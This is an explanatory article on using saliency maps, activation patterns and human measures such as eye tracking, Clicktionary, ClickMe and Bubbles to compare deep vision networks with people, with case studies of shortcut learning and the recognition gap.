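# Saliency Maps and Activation Patterns in Comparisons of Deep Networks with People

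## What saliency maps and activation patterns add to accuracy scores

A deep network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the word "horse", through a long chain of simple calculations. A training procedure runs the program on many labelled examples and adjusts its internal numbers until most of the answers are right, so engineers do not write the rule that connects photographs to words. That rule can consist of millions of numbers, and nobody can understand it by reading them directly.

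Some researchers compare deep networks with people because they want a working model of human vision. Others want to know whether a network will fail where a person would not. Researchers can compare accuracy by giving both the same pictures and counting the correct answers, but that count doesn't show how either reached its answers. Saliency maps and activation patterns can recover part of that information. A saliency map gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part influences a chosen output of the network. An activation pattern is the list of values that a set of units in a network takes in response to one input.

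### A network that sorts stars from moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. To the network, a picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A unit is a small calculation that takes in a list of numbers and produces one number, its activation. It multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function *g*:

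activation = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

A common choice of *g* keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a unit has two input pixels, with weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. If the pixels have brightness 1 and 0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the activation is 1. If the first pixel's brightness drops to 0, the total is −1 and the activation is 0.

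A layer is a set of units that process the same incoming values in parallel, and their activations become the next layer's inputs. Some authors call units "nodes". The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* matches nodes, layers and whole networks to neurons, regions and networks in the brain, an analogy that is useful if readers don't rely on it too heavily. In the star-and-moon network, every unit receives every value from the previous layer. Many image networks are instead convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.

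The last layer of a classifier usually has one unit per category, and each unit's activation is its category's output score. If the star unit gives 3.1 and the moon unit 0.4, the classifier answers "star". Accuracy measures only whether the highest-scoring category is correct.

A gradient measures how fast an output score changes when something else changes by a tiny amount. During training, the weights change. In comparisons with people, the trained network is held fixed and it is usually the pixels that change. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the star score by 0.02, the gradient for that pixel is about 2. Every pixel has its own gradient, and several kinds of saliency map start from these numbers. A gradient describes small changes around one particular picture, so it may not predict what would happen if somebody painted over the pixel.

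### Why equal accuracy does not mean an equal strategy

A visual strategy is the set of features an observer uses for a task and the way the observer turns them into a decision. Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three strategies solve the star-and-moon task. An observer could go by shape, or count white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. It could also go by position, because in the training pictures the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

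On new pictures made in the same way, all three strategies work, so no accuracy score from such pictures can separate them. People normally go by shape. The network had learned position, and when the researchers broke the link between position and category, it fell to guessing. Position was a shortcut: a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset but is not what the task was meant to test. (A convolutional network could not have taken this particular one, since its design makes position hard to use.)

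The people who set the task expected shape to be the answer, but nothing in the training pictures marked it as such. It is easy to attribute that expectation to the network without noticing. Geirhos and colleagues describe a tacit "same strategy assumption", the belief that human-like performance implies a human-like way of achieving it. Their warning comes from animal research, where rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour were in fact smelling the paint.

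This toy problem was designed to allow more than one strategy, but real photographs allow more than one too. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) note that networks can reach high accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using either shape or texture. So a network's success with one of these features is not evidence that people rely on it.

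How much this matters depends on what the network is for. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes functional models, which aim to capture a system's important behaviour, from mechanistic models, which aim to describe how that behaviour arises. For a functional model of a narrow task, matching accuracy is much of what is needed. For a mechanistic model it is necessary but not sufficient, since two very different computations can produce the same performance. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a standard under which brain models would have to match internal responses as well as behaviour, with the match judged against how much individual people or animals differ from one another.

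### The copyright tag in the horse photographs

The best-known case in which a saliency map exposed a shortcut comes from a 2015 paper by Bach, Montavon and colleagues. *Analyzing Classifiers* compared two programs on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with twenty categories of object to recognise, which computer-vision groups long used as a shared test. One program was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older and shallower design that measures small patches all over a picture, computes summary statistics of the measurements and applies a simple linear rule to them.

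The researchers scored both programs by average precision, which is high when a program ranks pictures that contain an object above those that do not. Over all twenty categories, the deep network was well ahead, at 72.12% against 59.99%. On horses, the two were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%, so those scores alone gave little reason to prefer either as a horse detector.

Bach and colleagues then computed saliency maps for both programs. On a picture of a horse, the deep network's map had high values on the animal. The Fisher vector map had high values in the bottom-left corner and almost nowhere else. When the researchers looked closely at that corner, they found a copyright tag.

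Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* and tested it by editing pictures. About one-fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. When the researchers cut it out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The map had shown the researchers where to look, but the edits are stronger evidence because they show that the tag affected the classifier's answer.

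A tag on a fifth of the pictures cannot by itself explain a score of 80%. In an appendix, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the preprint of the same paper, adds that many of the remaining horse pictures came from riding competitions and that the classifier relied on the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues also sorted the classifier's saliency maps for horse pictures into groups of similar maps, which showed that the single accuracy figure covered several strategies. Two groups centred on the tag (one for upright pictures, one for wide ones), another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and only one on the horse and rider.

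The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was picking up his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for any system that gets the right answers from an unintended cue.

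The program that relied on the tag was the older design, although people often retell the story as one about deep networks. The deep network had its own shortcut in a different category, aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers filled in the margins by repeating the edge pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced smooth bands of blue. The network came to use those bands as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing how the margins were filled had a strong effect on its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only after a program had grouped a large number of maps.

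In principle, accuracy scores could have caught the tag if the test set had its corners cropped off, just as moving the stars exposed the star-and-moon network. But someone has to think of cropping the corners, and according to the appendix, the tag went unnoticed for almost a decade in one of the field's most widely used tests. Nobody can try every way of varying a photograph. A saliency map can narrow the search, even when the pictures contain a cue that no person would have considered.

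### The question behind each tool

Researchers use a saliency map to ask which parts of an input influence an output. Each map is specific to one picture and one output, so the same photograph of a rider has one map for "horse" and another for "person".

Researchers use activation patterns to find out which inputs the network treats as alike. A single pattern means little on its own because it is a list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers compare patterns across many pictures. Suppose the next-to-last layer of the star-and-moon network gives nearly the same values for a star at the top right and a moon at the top right, but very different values for a star at the top left. Then that layer groups pictures by position and largely ignores shape, and a researcher could see this without looking at the network's answers. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison using brain recordings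 or people's judgements of similarity, which is the basis of representational similarity analysis (RSA).

Saliency maps and activation patterns partly fill each other's gaps. A saliency map shows which part of a picture mattered to the network, but not which property of that part. Activation patterns can show that the network represents two pictures similarly, without identifying the parts responsible. Software for this kind of work tends to offer both methods. For example, *DNNBrain*, a toolbox for relating networks to brains, includes routines for extracting activations and for mapping the salient parts of a stimulus.

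### Same regions, same features, same combination

The finding that a network and a person are "using the same information" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that a network and people use the same regions of the picture. A saliency map gives direct evidence about this, but a region contains many features. In the star-and-moon task the background is uninformative, so a map that divides the star score among the pixels would probably highlight the star, and therefore look sensible to a person, whether the network used shape, the number of white pixels or position.

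Showing that two systems rely on the same regions of an image does not show that they use the same features within those regions. When Bach and colleagues compared two classifiers on images of sheep, the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the texture of the wool, and the deep network on the animal's outline. Both features lie largely within a box drawn around the sheep, so checking only whether the influence fell on the animal would have made the classifiers look similar. Their average precision differed widely, at 49.58% for the Fisher vector classifier and 74.04% for the deep network. A finer map can help distinguish the outline from the wool, because they occupy somewhat different pixels, but it cannot distinguish features that share the same pixels. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat whose skin has the texture of an elephant's. Standard networks classify it as an elephant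 and people see a cat, although the evidence for both answers comes from the cat's body.

The strongest claim is that the network and people also combine the features in the same way. Suppose two features, A and B, can each be present or absent, and an observer answers "yes" or "no" by one of three rules.

| A | B | Both needed (AND) | Either is enough (OR) | Exactly one (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
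| absent | absent | no | no | no |
| present | absent | no | yes | yes |
| absent | present | no | yes | yes |
| present | present | yes | yes | no |

The XOR, OR and AND rules all use the same two features. On a picture that contains both, the AND observer and the OR observer give the same answer, and a saliency map could credit both features for either observer. Their answers differ only when one feature is missing. In the brain-imaging study *Different computations over the same inputs produce selective behavior*, people applied XOR, OR or AND to the same pair of inputs. The computation changed with the task, and the researchers traced four stages of it in each participant using magnetic recordings from outside the head.

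Activation patterns have no clear place on this ladder because they can resemble human data while the features behind them remain unknown. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* reports that network activations predict people's responses to new natural images better than other models do. It also argues that many features occur together in natural images, so a surprisingly simple one may be enough to produce the resemblance.

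### What "attends to" means

Papers in this field often report that a network "attends to" or "looks at" part of a picture, which is shorthand for saying that the part influences the network. For example, the appendix on the horse tag, which also covers networks that play video games, describes one such network's "attention" moving to the ball and later to the paddle. This "attention" is measured as the share of the saliency map that falls on each object.

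In psychology the word means something else. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* admits that definitions are many and sometimes conflict, but settles on a core: attention is the flexible control of limited computational resources. A person who attends to one corner of a photograph has less capacity left for the others. An ordinary image classifier carries out the same calculations on every pixel of every picture, and the Fisher vector classifier spent no extra effort on the copyright tag. The tag simply counted for more in the total. Nor does attention guarantee influence in people, who can stare at a tag, read it, and still decide that the picture shows a horse because of the horse. (Some networks also contain components that engineers call "attention", which weight some parts of the input more heavily than others during the calculation. Those weights are a part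 of the network, and a saliency map is an estimate that somebody makes about it afterwards.)

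## Designing a fair comparison and measuring what people use

A researcher can find something human-like in almost any saliency map of a horse photograph. If the head scores high, that fits the idea that people look at heads, and if the legs do, that people recognize horses by their legs. The best protection is to write down, before computing any map, which result would count against the claim. For example, the claim that the star-and-moon network relies on shape can be tested, because it predicts that the network will keep working when the stars move to the moons' corners. The network's accuracy fell to chance in that test, so the claim was wrong. The claim that the network sees stars as people do is too vague to test this way.

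Comparisons are often difficult because nobody has decided which human behaviour a model ought to share. Lonnqvist and colleagues contrast crowding with visual illusions. In crowding, nearby objects prevent people from recognising an object, yet under some conditions adding more objects improves recognition again. Objects rarely appear alone, so Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that any successful recognition system must cope with crowding, and that researchers should reject a model of human vision that doesn't show both effects. Many deep networks don't show both, though adding a stage that divides the picture into objects can fix this. With illusions, it is unclear which ones matter for vision, people vary widely in how strongly they experience them, and some people are not fooled by certain illusions at all, so a network that is immune to an illusion has not clearly failed.

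Lepori and Firestone (2020) publicly registered their hypotheses, sample sizes, exclusion rules and analyses before running any of the five experiments in *Can you hear me now?*, a study of how people hear distorted speech. A saliency study has even more to fix in advance, because the network, the output, the method for computing the map, the human data and the agreement score can each change the answer.

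### Performance and competence

A bad score counts against a claim only if the test gave both sides a fair chance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, while performance is what the system does when tested. A native speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim".

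Psychologists who study infants and animals routinely rely on this distinction. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. In experiments, infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected things to fall. Sometimes a fairer test still finds a difference. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

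Firestone proposes three ways of making comparisons between people and machines fairer, and illustrates each with a result that changed once somebody tried it.

A fair comparison gives the network the same limits as people. Engineers can make a network change its answer from "orange" to "power drill" by altering a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing. But people see the picture through a screen and their eyes, and some alterations are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary 8-bit display. These altered pictures, called adversarial examples, therefore do not prove that networks process images in an alien way, as many researchers thought. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) looked for alterations that would still fool networks when the picture first passed through a model of the retina. To make a network call a cat a dog under that condition, the alteration had to add features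 that also look dog-like to people, and people who glimpsed the picture called it a dog.

A fair comparison gives people the same constraints as the network. Some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". A person would call the same picture a mess of grey bars, but the network must choose from a fixed list of categories. Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people a short list that included the network's label, and they picked that label more often than chance. This is a modest result, since a label can beat chance by fitting only slightly better than the alternatives. Later work cited by Funke and colleagues found that the choice of pictures and labels has a large effect on whether people and networks appear similar in such a study.

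Giving everyone the same test is sometimes unfair. Researchers who study reward use water for rats, stickers for children and money for adults, because money would not motivate a rat. Firestone's main example from machine vision is the recognition gap, described below. He also cites the preference of many networks for texture over shape, which weakened when researchers retrained them on pictures whose texture was useless as a cue. The retrained network has different weights, so its success shows that the design can learn to use shape, but the original network still went by texture. A saliency map describes one trained network, so a study that uses one should say whether its claim concerns that network or everything its design could learn.

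Human performance needs the same scrutiny. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people, unlike algorithms, get tired when they repeat a task, and that they cannot set aside what they already know about the things in the picture. Researchers can also overestimate human ability, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against this inflated idea. The remedy is to test people on the pictures used in the comparison, including those on which everybody assumes they would do well.

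### Closed contours

Funke and colleagues examined three comparisons in which a control changed the conclusion. In their own experiment, the task was to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline. Each picture showed one main figure of three to nine straight lines, either closed or open, surrounded by distractors of one or two lines. Psychologists believe that people solve this by contour integration, linking the pieces of a line across the picture. Networks seem to rely mainly on local detail, so the researchers expected the task to be hard for them.

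After training on such pictures, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reached 99.95% accuracy, while people reached 88.39%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people chose which of two intervals had contained the closed outline, while the network classified single pictures. The network's high accuracy does not by itself show that it learned what "closed" means or that it integrates contours as people do.

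The researchers then tested the same network, without further training, on fifteen variations of the pictures. It did well when the lines were curved, when the main figure had more sides than in training, and when the distractors were missing. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour. People scored 90.52% with white lines instead of black, and the researchers expected them to do well on the other variations too.

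As a second control, the researchers tested whether the task needed contour integration at all. They used BagNet-33, a modified ResNet-50 that can use only what fits inside patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It cannot follow a line across the picture, yet it scored close to 90%. Because BagNet-33 bases its decision on separate evidence from each patch, the researchers could map that evidence directly. An important clue was a short line with a loose end, which had to belong to an open main figure because the distractors all had long lines.

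ResNet-50 seems not to have used the same trick. In one of the fifteen variations, the distractors also contained short lines, and BagNet-33 failed while ResNet-50 still did well. The map of BagNet-33's evidence had therefore given a plausible but apparently wrong account of how ResNet-50 did the task.

High accuracy on this task is therefore not evidence of contour integration, and how ResNet-50 solved it remains unknown. Funke and colleagues, citing Firestone, concede that the network's failures did not prove it lacked a concept of closedness. A network trained only on black lines might fail on white ones for reasons unrelated to closedness.

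### Same or different

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test has 23 problems. In each, the solver sees two groups of drawings made of simple shapes and has to find the rule that separates them. Some rules are spatial, such as whether one shape encloses another, and others depend on whether two shapes are the same.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained convolutional networks of up to six layers on these problems. The networks learned the spatial rules but did poorly on same-different problems. A version with an attention mechanism did not have this weakness. The researchers concluded that feedback processes found in human vision, such as attention and working memory, are probably important for this kind of reasoning. Others went further, citing the work as showing that feed-forward networks, which pass information through their layers in only one direction, cannot learn same-different relations.

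Funke and colleagues tried ResNet-50, which is also a feed-forward network but is much deeper and had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems with 28,000 training pictures per problem, far fewer than the million in the earlier study. Feedback is therefore not strictly necessary for these problems. The success of the attention version had shown only that such a mechanism can help.

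Firestone uses the same earlier study for the opposite purpose, as a model example of a difference that remains under a fair test. Human limitations cannot explain the difference, because people do better than the networks. People and networks choose between the same two answers, and the drawings were not tailored to people in any obvious way. Even ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network in the earlier study was no better than chance after a million examples. He knew of ResNet-50's success and described it in a footnote as an inefficient, brute-force solution.

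The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. ResNet-50's success refutes the claim that feed-forward networks cannot solve these problems. Such networks may still need many more examples than people do, and with only 1,000 training pictures ResNet-50 did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones. But Funke and colleagues object that adults have a lifetime of visual experience before the experiment, so counting only the examples seen during it ignores an enormous head start. This objection seems right, and it means that we can't attribute the difference in the number of examples needed to feedback without comparing learners who have similar earlier experience.

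### The recognition gap

Ullman and colleagues (2016) wanted to know how little of a picture people need. They cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution step by step until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. Near that limit, a tiny further reduction made recognition collapse. The recognition gap measures the size of this drop:

recognition gap = share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable piece − share who recognise a slightly reduced, unrecognisable piece

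If 90% of people recognise one piece and 20% recognise the other, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer-vision programs given the same pieces. The researchers concluded that people depend on precise arrangements of features in a way that the programs do not, and that human vision uses features and processes "that are critical for recognition" and missing from current models.

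But people had selected the pieces. A piece that a person can only just recognise may show far more or far less than a program needs to recognise it, and in either case removing a little more will change little. Funke and colleagues therefore had a program, Bag​Net-33, select its own pieces. It started with the whole picture, took the best of the slightly smaller or blurrier versions, and repeated this until every further reduction brought its probability for the correct category below 0.5. On the pieces it selected from the original photographs, its average gap was 0.99, even though Funke and colleagues defined the gap more strictly than Ullman and colleagues, comparing each piece with the best of its reduced versions instead of the worst.

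The figure of 0.99 does not show that BagNet-33 is more sensitive than people, because the two gaps measure different things. The human gap is the difference between the shares of people who recognize each image, and it is smoothed out because individuals fail at slightly different points. BagNet-33's gap is the difference between two probabilities from a single network, such as 0.9999 and 0.0002 for a picture of glasses. The network also has an unusual design, so its results can't be generalized to all others, but one case is enough to refute the claim that machine vision lacks sharp limits of this kind.

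The only part of the original finding that still holds is that people and the network need different pieces. Funke and colleagues point out that the argument about "critical" features could equally be applied to people. In another study, people had only a small recognition gap on pieces selected by a machine, but nobody would conclude from this that human vision lacks something critical for recognising objects.

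### Where people look

Comparing a saliency map with people requires a human importance map, which scores each part of an image using people's fixations, clicks, ratings or recognition performance. These data measure different things, and the choice among them can determine a study's result.

Eye tracking is the most familiar way to measure which parts of a picture people use. A camera records the points where a viewer's eyes come to rest, called fixations. The researcher pools the fixations of many viewers and blurs them into a smooth map. People see sharply only in a small central part of the visual field, so a fixation shows where someone pointed their sharpest vision.

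Fixations show where people looked, but people can look at something without using it, and they can also recognise a horse from its outline in the corner of their eye. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, note that researchers typically record fixations while people view pictures passively, which makes it difficult to tie the fixations to object recognition. If the network's task is to name the object, the viewers should have the same task. Fixation maps also tend to be high near the middle of the picture whatever it shows, which is called centre bias.

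Eye tracking is slow and expensive, so some large datasets use a substitute. SALICON has maps for about 10,000 photographs, derived from the mouse movements of people who explored the pictures without any particular task. Mouse tracking scales better than a laboratory eye-tracking study, but the resulting maps reflect eye movements less directly.

### Clicktionary

Linsley and colleagues built the online game Clicktionary to find out which parts of a picture help people recognise an object. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph, while the other, the student, sees a blank square. The teacher moves the mouse over the parts that seem most informative, and 18-by-18-pixel patches of the 300-by-300-pixel photograph appear on the student's screen. The student types guesses until one is right. Teams do better when they need fewer patches, and the players swap roles after each round.

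Several rules keep the teacher from gaming the task. After the teacher clicks, squares keep appearing under the cursor at short random intervals until the student gives the right answer or skips the picture. Each square must lie close to the previous one, so the teacher can't scatter samples across the picture. The student starts with a blank picture because a blurred one would give away the general scene.

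The two main experiments used 200 photographs from ImageNet, 100 in each, plus ten pictures from the recognition-gap study. Forty-six people took part in one experiment and fourteen in the other. *Clicktionary* (2017), an earlier account of the game, says that the recognition-gap study needed about 14,000 participants for its ten pictures, far more than the game did.

Each pixel's score is the average number of squares that covered it across pairs of players. To check that the maps were stable, the researchers split the players into two random halves and correlated the halves' average maps. The rank correlation was 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in the other, where 1 means that the two maps have all pixels in the same order and about 0 means that their orders are unrelated. This kind of agreement between people is the basis of the human ceiling, the reference for judging a network's agreement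 with people.

A Clicktionary map records what one person thought would help another person, corrected to some extent by whether it did help. It has some distortions of its own:

- The cursor has to travel. If the teacher moves from a horse's head to its legs, the squares in between also count, even though the teacher may have cared little about them.
- Skill changes the map. Pairs who needed fewer squares produced more concentrated maps, and they also agreed more with one another.
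- The question may differ from the network's. Students only had to say "dog", while an ImageNet network has to tell a border collie from other breeds. The parts that identify a dog need not be the parts that identify the breed.

Even the scoring rule depends on a theory about which squares matter most. In the 2017 version, Linsley and colleagues gave each square a score equal to its place in the sequence divided by the total number of squares. If a student recognised the object after twenty squares, the first square scored 0.05 and the last scored 1. They reasoned that the last squares triggered recognition. However, they had also told teachers to choose their starting point carefully, and this rule gives that point the lowest score. The later paper counts all squares equally.

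Maps made from clicks can differ greatly from maps of where people look. In a third experiment, Linsley and colleagues had twelve players play the game on photographs from SALICON, then compared the results with the SALICON maps. The correlation was 0.14, although the players agreed well among themselves (0.85). A network that matched one of these maps closely would therefore match the other badly. Some of the gap probably reflects the difference between a recognition task and free exploration, so the result can't be used to judge eye tracking during recognition.

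### ClickMe

Clicktionary needs two people online at the same time, which limited it to a few hundred pictures. In *Learning What and Where to Attend* (2018), Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues replaced the student with a deep convolutional network and called the new game ClickMe.

The player sees an ImageNet photograph with its category written above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognising that category. Meanwhile, the network receives the picture with only the painted parts visible. Each dab of the brush covers 14 by 14 pixels for the player but reveals 21 by 21 to the network, because the researchers wanted the network to succeed within a few seconds to keep the game lively. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's five highest-scoring answers, or after seven seconds. The player earns more points when more time is left, and top scorers could win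 gift cards.

Over about eight months in 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. The researchers kept every map, whether or not the network had recognised the object. On average, that makes about 2.4 maps per photograph, whereas a Clicktionary map averages over many more players. ClickMe is therefore much better for training networks or comparing results over thousands of pictures, and worse for close study of a single one. Maps that two random players made of the same picture correlated at 0.58 on average, against 0.18 for two players and two different pictures. (These figures come from individuals, so they can't be set beside the 0.88 for the averaged halves in Clicktionary.)

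The researchers also tested whether people can use the marked regions. They flashed pictures for 400 milliseconds and asked 120 people whether each showed an animal. One group saw the regions that ClickMe players had marked, and the other saw the regions with high SALICON scores. The first group reached its best performance once 40% of the marked regions were visible, which was 6% of the picture. The second group reached that level only with the whole picture visible. This is better evidence than the maps alone because it shows that the marked regions are sufficient for at least one simple decision. It doesn't show that people rely on them when the whole picture is visible, or that they would be enough to identify the species.

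### Could the network shape the human maps?

If players whose partner was a network learned which parts it needed, their maps would partly describe the network, and using those maps to compare networks with people would be circular.

Linsley and colleagues argue that players did not learn the network's preferences. The average player saw 380 pictures from a game with 1,000 categories, too few to learn what the network preferred for each. Players also did not know how the game showed the painted regions to the network. If they had been learning its preferences, their success should have risen with practice, but the 200 most frequent players helped the network answer correctly in 53.64% of the first half of their rounds and 53.61% of the second half. On the ten pictures that appeared in both games, ClickMe maps correlated with Clicktionary maps at 0.59, about as well as maps from the two Clicktionary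 experiments correlated with each other on the same pictures (0.55).

The practice result is the most convincing of these. The number of categories matters less, because a player could learn a general habit, such as painting patches of fur, that works for hundreds of animals. Ten pictures are also a small sample for a dataset of almost 200,000.

There is a further route that doesn't require players to learn anything. The network decides when to stop. If it recognises a zebra after one stroke across the stripes, the map ends there, and nobody finds out where the player would have painted next. If it doesn't recognise a teapot, the player goes on for the full seven seconds and covers much more of the picture. The size of the marked area can therefore depend on what the network finds easy, even if the player's choices don't. The network recognised the object in about half of the rounds. (The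 paper gives 47% in one place as the share of successes and in another as the share of rounds that ran out of time.)

ClickMe is still usable despite these problems. The most frequent players did not improve, which suggests that the network had little effect on where they painted. But a careful study would check that its result still holds for rounds that ran the full seven seconds, which the network did not cut short. It would also avoid testing a network that closely resembles the partner network, or at least repeat the main result with human data collected without a network's help.

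### Showing people random pieces

Clicks depend on people knowing what helps them, and they may not know. Lepori and Firestone studied voice commands that engineers had distorted so that a speech-recognition program could still recognize them but people heard noise. In earlier work, no listener could write down the hidden words. Lepori and Firestone gave people easier tasks. Listeners could tell which of two clips contained speech when the other was the same clip played backwards, complete familiar phrases that began in distorted speech, and answer simple sums, so they had taken in more than they could report. The speech program was not a deep network, but the same gap between perception and report matters for any study that asks people to describe what they perceive.

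"Bubbles", a method that Gosselin and Schyns introduced in 2001, avoids asking people what they use. (The squares in Clicktionary are also called bubbles, but there a person chooses where they go.) The researcher covers a picture with a mask that has a few small holes at random positions, and the participant tries to answer a question about it, such as whether a face is male or female. The next trial has new holes. After many trials, the researcher computes for each position:

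score = correct trials in which the position was visible ÷ all trials in which it was visible

Suppose a participant is right on 75% of all trials. Part of the cheek was visible in 200 trials, and the participant got 150 of them right, so the cheek's score is 0.75 and seeing it made no difference. An eye was also visible in 200 trials, and the participant got 180 of them right. Its score of 0.90 suggests that seeing the eye helped. The map comes from the participant's successes and failures, so the participant doesn't have to say, or even know, what was useful.

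"Bubbles" is a reverse correlation method, which means it relates people's decisions to random changes in the picture. Linsley and colleagues say that such methods typically need thousands of trials per person, even for faces or artificial objects that vary little in shape. Researchers can pool trials across pictures of faces by lining up the eyes and mouths, but photographs of dogs in different poses don't line up, so each needs its own map. Showing a picture only through holes also changes the task. A participant who can't see the outline of a face may rely on details that they would normally ignore, and the size of the holes limits which features can be seen whole.

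A map of single positions also can't show how people combine features. Imagine a two-choice task in which an eye and the mouth are each visible in a random half of the trials. An AND observer answers correctly when both are visible, an OR observer when at least one is, and each guesses otherwise. The AND observer is right on 62.5% of all trials and 75% of those that show the eye, compared with 87.5% and 100% for the OR observer. Seeing the eye therefore raises both observers' accuracy 12.5 points above their overall average, and so does seeing the mouth. To tell the observers apart, the researcher has to look at trials that showed exactly one of the two parts, where the AND observer is right half the time and the OR observer always. "Bubbles" records the necessary information, but splitting the trials this way requires even more of them.

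Researchers can give a network the same masked pictures they give people and compute both maps with the same formula. This comes closer to equal conditions than comparing people's clicks with a map computed from gradients. It may still disadvantage a network that has never seen a masked picture, the kind of performance limit Firestone describes.

### Asking people to rate patches

In a rating study, the researcher cuts the picture into overlapping patches, shows them one at a time and asks people how informative or recognisable each one is. A pixel's score is the average rating of the patches that contain it. The procedure is simple, and every part of the picture gets a score. This is an advantage over clicks, which can leave a region unmarked either because it is useless or because the player never reached it.

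The map measures people's opinions about isolated patches. People may give a low rating to a patch of blurred brown that completes the outline of a horse in the full picture, and a high rating to a sharp, recognisable saddle that nobody would need to recognise the horse. The same people can also produce different maps depending on whether they are asked "How meaningful is this patch?" or "How much does this patch help you recognise a horse?" If the claim is about what people can extract from a patch, a forced choice such as "horse or cow?" is likely to be more sensitive than a rating.

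### Which measure suits which claim

Eye tracking, clicks and ratings all produce maps of regions, so they cannot support claims about which features people use within a region or how they combine those features. To test such claims, researchers have to change the pictures and record people's answers. The table lists a suitable human measure for each kind of claim and a result that would count against it.

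| Claim about the network | Suitable human measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on the regions that people look at | Eye tracking while people do the network's task | Its map matches people's fixations on this picture no better than their fixations on other pictures |
| It relies on the regions that people consider informative | Clicks or patch ratings | Its map is high mainly where people rarely click or give low ratings |
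| It relies on the regions that help people recognise the object | "Bubbles", or recognition of cropped pieces | People do just as well when the regions with high scores in its map are hidden |
| It uses the same features as people within those regions | People's answers to pictures in which one feature has changed, such as texture but not shape | The change alters the network's answers but not people's, or the reverse |
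| It combines features as people do | People's answers when each feature is present alone, together with the other, or absent | People need both features and the network needs only one, or the reverse |

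## Computing a saliency map for a network

Researchers compare the human data with a saliency map computed from the network. They can compute this map by tracing the calculation backwards from the chosen output score to the pixels, or by changing the picture and measuring how the score changes.

Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between maps was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is often not an error, because the methods measure different quantities. A researcher therefore needs to know what a method computes before interpreting its map.

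### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an easy case. Suppose the score for "horse" were just a weighted sum of the pixels:

*S*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The size of each weight would then show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to any one picture it behaves almost like one. The weights of that approximation are the gradients:

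*w*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

The symbol ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ stands for the gradient for pixel *i*, with all the other pixels held fixed. A program computes every gradient in a single backward pass from the output score through the layers to the pixels. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, so each pixel has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each and kept the largest.

Gradients are uninformative where a score has levelled off. Take the function

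*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

which adds two inputs but never goes above 1. The inputs could be the evidence for a horse from its head and from its legs, with 1 as complete certainty. At *x*₁ = 1.5 and *x*₂ = 0.5 the sum is 2, so the output is 1. A slight change to either input leaves the sum well above 1 and the output where it was. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), even though the output would be 0 without these inputs. This is called saturation.

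### Guided backpropagation

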